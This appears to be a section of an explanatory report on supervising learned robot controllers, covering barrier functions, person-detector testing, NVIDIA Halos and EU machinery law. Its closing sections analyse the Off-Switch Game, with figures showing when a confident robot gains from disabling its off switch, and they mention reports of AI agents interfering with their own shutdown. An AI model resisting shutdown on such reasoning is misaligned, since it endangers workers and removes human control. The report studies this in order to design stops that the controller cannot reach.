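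If the person walks towards the arm at speed u, the spare distance shrinks at v + u, and the limit becomes v ≤ γh − u. When the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the spare distance is 0.3 metres, the limit is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0, so the arm would have to back away at 1.0 metre per second. It could stand still only with at least 0.8 metres to spare. As the gap closed, the arm would have to retreat faster, up to nearly the person's speed. If the machine tool is behind the arm, no command can satisfy the condition.

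The mathematical guarantee that the margin never becomes negative therefore holds only if, at every moment, the arm can carry out some command that satisfies the inequality. A person who approaches fast enough can make that impossible.

To supervise a learned model, a program takes each movement the model outputs and searches for the closest one that satisfies the inequality and the motors' limits. A movement that is already safe passes through unchanged. Jäger and colleagues note that such filters can cause chattering, in which commands switch rapidly back and forth.

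### The barrier on a real arm

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to speed and separation monitoring on a UR10e arm. The program predicts how close the person and the arm would come if the arm had to stop, and the barrier is that distance minus a fixed 0.25 metres. The prediction allows 0.15 seconds for reaction and assumes braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. It uses the person's measured speed, assumes that their current acceleration continues, and updates 500 times a second.

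The simulations compared three controllers on the same pick-and-place path with the same recordings of human movement. The baseline stays on the path and slows down under a conventional speed limit, which assumes that the person approaches at a constant speed. Method I uses the barrier and lets the arm leave its path to avoid the person. Method II also uses the barrier, but it can slow the arm along the path and lets it stray only within a set tolerance. Each simulation covered 15,000 seconds, or a little over four hours.

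| Result | Baseline | Method I | Method II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed in simulation | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Target points reached in simulation | 100% | 62.9% | 92.9% |
| Average pace compared with the plan | 15% | – | 81% |
| Average path error in simulation | – | 3.84 cm | 1.43 cm |
| Average path error on the real arm | – | 2.32 cm | 1.13 cm |

The paper's headline figure, a 63% reduction in error, compares Method II with Method I in simulation. On the real arm, the reduction was 51%. Error here means how far the arm strayed from its planned path, so neither figure measures how much safer people were. The baseline has no entry because it cannot leave the path.

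Method II's large gain in output over the baseline comes partly from a less cautious assumption about people. With the study's settings and a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a conventional limit makes an arm moving at 1.0 metre per second start slowing when a person is 1.48 metres away. The new barrier lets the arm keep that speed until it is about 0.7 metres from a person who is standing still.

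She may then step forward. If she reaches 1.6 metres per second in half a second, she covers 0.48 metres in the 0.55 seconds the arm needs to stop, and the arm covers 0.35. That totals 0.83 metres, but only 0.7 metres separate them, so the arm would have to move out of her way as well as brake. Assuming that everyone is always walking towards the robot reduces production, but it allows for a sudden step like this.

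The real arm had the same weakness. When a person approached quickly, the barrier value sometimes fell below zero because the arm could not reverse at once and was still moving towards them. The arm then braked or backed away. Parma and colleagues suggest that a larger fixed distance would help, but they do not report how often the value fell below zero or how close the arm came to the person. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" is too strong, because the guarantee does not hold when the value is below zero.

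The equipment also fell well short of a certified safety function. A stereo camera tracked 18 points on the person's body, and a radar-camera sensor checked position. The program ran in Python on a fast desktop processor. In 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour, it failed to find an answer within its two-millisecond limit and repeated the previous command. A single repeat is harmless, but a designer would need evidence that a long series of them could not occur. The arm followed a conventional planned path, so the experiment did not test the barrier with the more unusual commands that a learned model might produce.

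### How much testing would a person detector need?

A barrier function works only if the distance it receives is accurate. If the camera software misses a worker, the supervisor will set the speed limit as if the cell were empty. A laser scanner avoids this problem because it measures distance without a learned model, but it cannot distinguish a person from a pallet. This hardly matters in a fixed cell, but a mobile robot that treated every pallet as a person might never get down a warehouse aisle, so its designers have a strong reason to use a learned detector.

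The designer then has to show that the detector rarely fails, and the rule of three gives a quick estimate of how much testing that takes:

1. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT).
2. For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a detector with a rate right at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure. That means e^(−λT) = 0.05.
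3. Taking logarithms gives λT = ln 20, or almost exactly 3.
4. The required time is therefore T = 3/λ. For a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, it is about 3 million hours.

The test would take about 3 million hours of operation if no dangerous failures occurred. One robot running continuously would need 342 years to complete it, and a fleet of 1,000 would need 125 days. One dangerous failure would extend the test to about 4.7 million hours, and two would extend it to 6.3 million.

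The test hours also have to resemble real use, so hours behind a barrier provide little evidence. Retraining means starting the test again, so a company with 1,000 robots that updated its detector every three months would never finish the test on any version.

Recorded video and simulation can supply encounters with people much faster than real operation can, but the dangerous gaps are likely to be situations that nobody thought to record.

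### Two detectors with the same blind spot

Using two detectors could greatly reduce the testing needed to show that a system rarely misses people. If each detector misses one person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person only once in a million encounters. By the rule of three, an engineer could establish each detector's miss rate with about 3,000 encounters and no misses, whereas testing the combined rate directly would take 3 million.

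A second copy of the same model adds almost no protection, because both copies make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that learned components are prone to correlated and design-level faults, which replication does not remove. It favours different algorithms or different types of sensor. Radar, for instance, can back up a camera in the dark because it does not need light.

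Different sensors can still struggle with the same scenes. In this invented example, the two detectors make independent errors within each kind of scene:

| Scene | Share of encounters | Each detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in plain view | 99% | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| Worker half hidden behind castings | 1% | 9% | 0.81% |
| **All encounters** | **100%** | **about 0.1%** | **about 0.008%** |

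Each detector misses about one person in 1,000 overall. Both detectors miss the same person about once in 12,000, roughly 80 times the one-in-a-million rate expected if their misses were independent. This is the same problem as a common-cause failure in a pair of relays, except that nothing has broken. An engineer can discover it only by testing the detectors together on hard scenes.

The designer has much less to prove about a learned detector if it can only add caution. Suppose a laser scanner always stops the arm when anything enters the protective field, and a learned detector slows the arm earlier if it recognises a person farther away. If the detector misses someone, the arm does not slow early, but the scanner still stops it. If the detector can also shrink the field or switch the scanner off, a miss can put the worker in danger.

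### What Halos for Robotics does

The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics on 22 June 2026, a safety platform that combines a computer for running AI models with hardware and software for supervising them. All claims about how it works and how well it performs come from the company.

The computer, IGX Thor, includes a "safety island", a processor with its own power, clocks and connections that is physically isolated from the part that runs the AI. NVIDIA describes this processor as capable of SIL 3, one level above what the robot standard requires for the loading arm's stop. It also says the chip has more than 22,000 fault-detection mechanisms. These features address broken hardware and errors made while developing it, but do not address how often a vision model misses a person.

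One part of Halos uses cameras mounted around a building. In NVIDIA's example, a driverless forklift loads a trailer, but its own sensors mistake the cargo and the trailer walls for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. The system deals with this as follows:

1. A learned model tracks people and vehicles through the building's cameras.
2. Another program combines the reports from different cameras, passes on those with high confidence and discards any that arrive late.
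3. If the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, a rule-based program on the safety island temporarily mutes the forklift's own safety system.
4. If a worker steps into the area, the program switches the forklift's safety system back on.
5. A separate monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and scenes unlike the training data. If it finds a problem, the forklift's own safety system also comes back on.

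The fallback is sensible because a camera fault restores the older protection. But the muting in step 3 lets a learned model disable a safeguard. If the cameras miss a worker and the monitor detects nothing unusual, she is near a forklift whose own safety system is muted.

A high confidence threshold in step 2 is right for a report that the area is empty, but for a report that someone has entered, it could delay or discard a doubtful sighting of a real person. NVIDIA says developers can customise this logic, so they could use a low threshold for entries. They could also follow the relay designer's example and let the muting lapse unless a fresh "clear" signal arrives every fraction of a second.

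NVIDIA claims that the arrangement gives higher output and more reliable safety than onboard sensors alone, and that safety and productivity "are no longer in tension". It gives no miss rate, test hours or injury data to support this. The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the trailer-loading concept. At launch, the software was in early access and TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the main components for certification readiness.

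NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory, approved by an American accreditation board, for products that use Halos. Customers take the laboratory's certificate to an outside body for final certification. The certificate could spare them from repeating work on the same components, but the outside body's check is more important because NVIDIA has a commercial interest in products built on its own platform. Agility is the first company to adopt the platform, for the system that detects people around its Digit humanoids.

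### Standards for AI in safety functions

The main international document on the subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report. It covers AI used inside a safety function, AI in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and AI used to design safety functions. In the cell, these would be a learned person detector that triggers the stop, a learned loading model protected by an ordinary scanner, and an AI tool that helps an engineer write the stop program. The report describes risks and methods but sets no requirements that a manufacturer could claim to meet.

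A series called TS 22440 is meant to supply them:

| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | Describes risks and methods | Published in January 2024 |
| TS 22440-1 | Requirements | DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project listing, gives a start date of February 2025 |
| TS 22440-2 | Guidance | ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* sets out its scope |
| TS 22440-3 | Examples of application | Comments on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* |

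NVIDIA says it convenes the work on TS 22440, and in June 2026 it still called the specification "upcoming". Until it is published, a manufacturer can use the general functional safety standards, but those were written mainly for hardware failures and hand-written software.

### What European law will require

European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets binding requirements for machines sold in the EU. It replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Several of its rules fit the idea of a supervisor that a learned controller cannot alter:

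- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.
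- The emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and it may only back up other safeguards, not replace them.
- For these self-evolving machines, software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety decisions and keep them for a year.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, adds that an independent body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. This excludes an ordinary scanner but could clearly include a machine-learned person detector that keeps adapting. It is less clear whether the wording covers a detector that its manufacturer trains once and then freezes.

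A manufacturer of such a machine also faced requirements for high-risk systems under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machinery. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

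EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not eliminate them, but warns that the result depends on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation could apply for more than eighteen months before its detailed AI requirements do. During that time, its general safety requirements apply in full, and manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show they comply.

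The 2026 amendments also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component to components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The model that loads castings is used for production, but its failure could endanger a worker if nothing else stops the arm. A manufacturer with an independent stop can therefore argue more strongly that the model is not a safety component. If regulators accept that argument, companies will have another reason to keep the supervisor separate.

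### Why would a robot leave its off switch alone?

A supervisor is useful only if the machine it supervises cannot disable it. Some AI researchers have asked whether a machine could have a reason not to disable its supervisor. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of a robot that aims to benefit a human but is unsure what would benefit her. The robot can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

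Suppose the robot plans to load a casting. It calculates a 70% chance that this is worth 10 to the worker and a 30% chance that it is worth −20, perhaps because she is about to reach into the machine tool. The expected values are:

- **Act at once:** 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1.
- **Switch off:** 0.
- **Announce and wait:** 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, if the worker allows the action when it is good for her and presses the switch when it is bad.

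Waiting is better than acting by 6 because the worker's decision informs the robot about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than acting if the human always decides correctly, and that it is strictly better if the robot also considers both a good and a bad outcome possible.

The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain or the human less reliable. In the table, the worker makes the wrong decision at a fixed rate, which is simpler than the original model, where she errs mostly when little is at stake:

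| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, worker never wrong | Wait, worker wrong 10% of the time | Acting is better if she is wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 46% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 2% of the time |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 0% of the time |

If the robot is 70% certain that its action is right, it should still defer to the worker even if she is wrong almost half the time. If it is 99% certain, an error rate of just over 2% gives it a reason to disable the switch. A completely certain robot has nothing to learn from her, so any chance of a mistaken stop counts against waiting. Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch.

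A robot that wrongly assigns a 100% chance to a good outcome will calculate that it should bypass a worker who is trying to prevent an injury. Miscalibrated confidence would therefore weaken this argument, just as it weakens abstention.

The result also requires the robot's goal to be the human's benefit. If its goal is to load castings, at 10 points each, a press of the switch gives it no information about that goal and only loses it points. The loss from waiting must also be small. In the 99% case, waiting gains only 0.2, so a delay that lost more than that would cancel the benefit. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the opposite problem, in which a robot is so uncertain that it keeps asking and is too inefficient to be useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human can also send messages to the robot and has no incentive to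 lie in them.

The game is more useful as an argument about what to aim for than as a description of present robots. Training does not ensure that a vision-language-action model treats a person's stop command as evidence about her wishes. The concern also has some experimental support, since researchers have reported AI agents interfering with their own shutdown in software tests.

### Putting the stop out of reach

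Engineers build the stop so that the controller cannot prevent it, which avoids the question of incentives. In the cell, the learned model sends movement commands to the drives. The scanner and the emergency stop act through separate wiring, and safe torque off prevents the motors from producing torque whatever commands arrive. The model's computer should have no output that can restore the power and no network access that would let it change the safety settings. The stop then works the same way whether the model is well trained, badly trained or under an intruder's control.

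The separation has to be physical as well as electrical. An arm trained to press buttons on the machine tool might also press the cell's reset button, so that button should be out of reach of the arm as well as the worker. A humanoid could walk up to any control made for human hands, but a reset that needs a key or coded card carried by a person would be harder for it to operate by accident.

For a two-legged robot, the stop also includes the controller that sits the robot down. The learned model must not be able to change this controller. An engineer also has to verify that the controller can keep the robot balanced, which is much harder than checking that a relay has opened.
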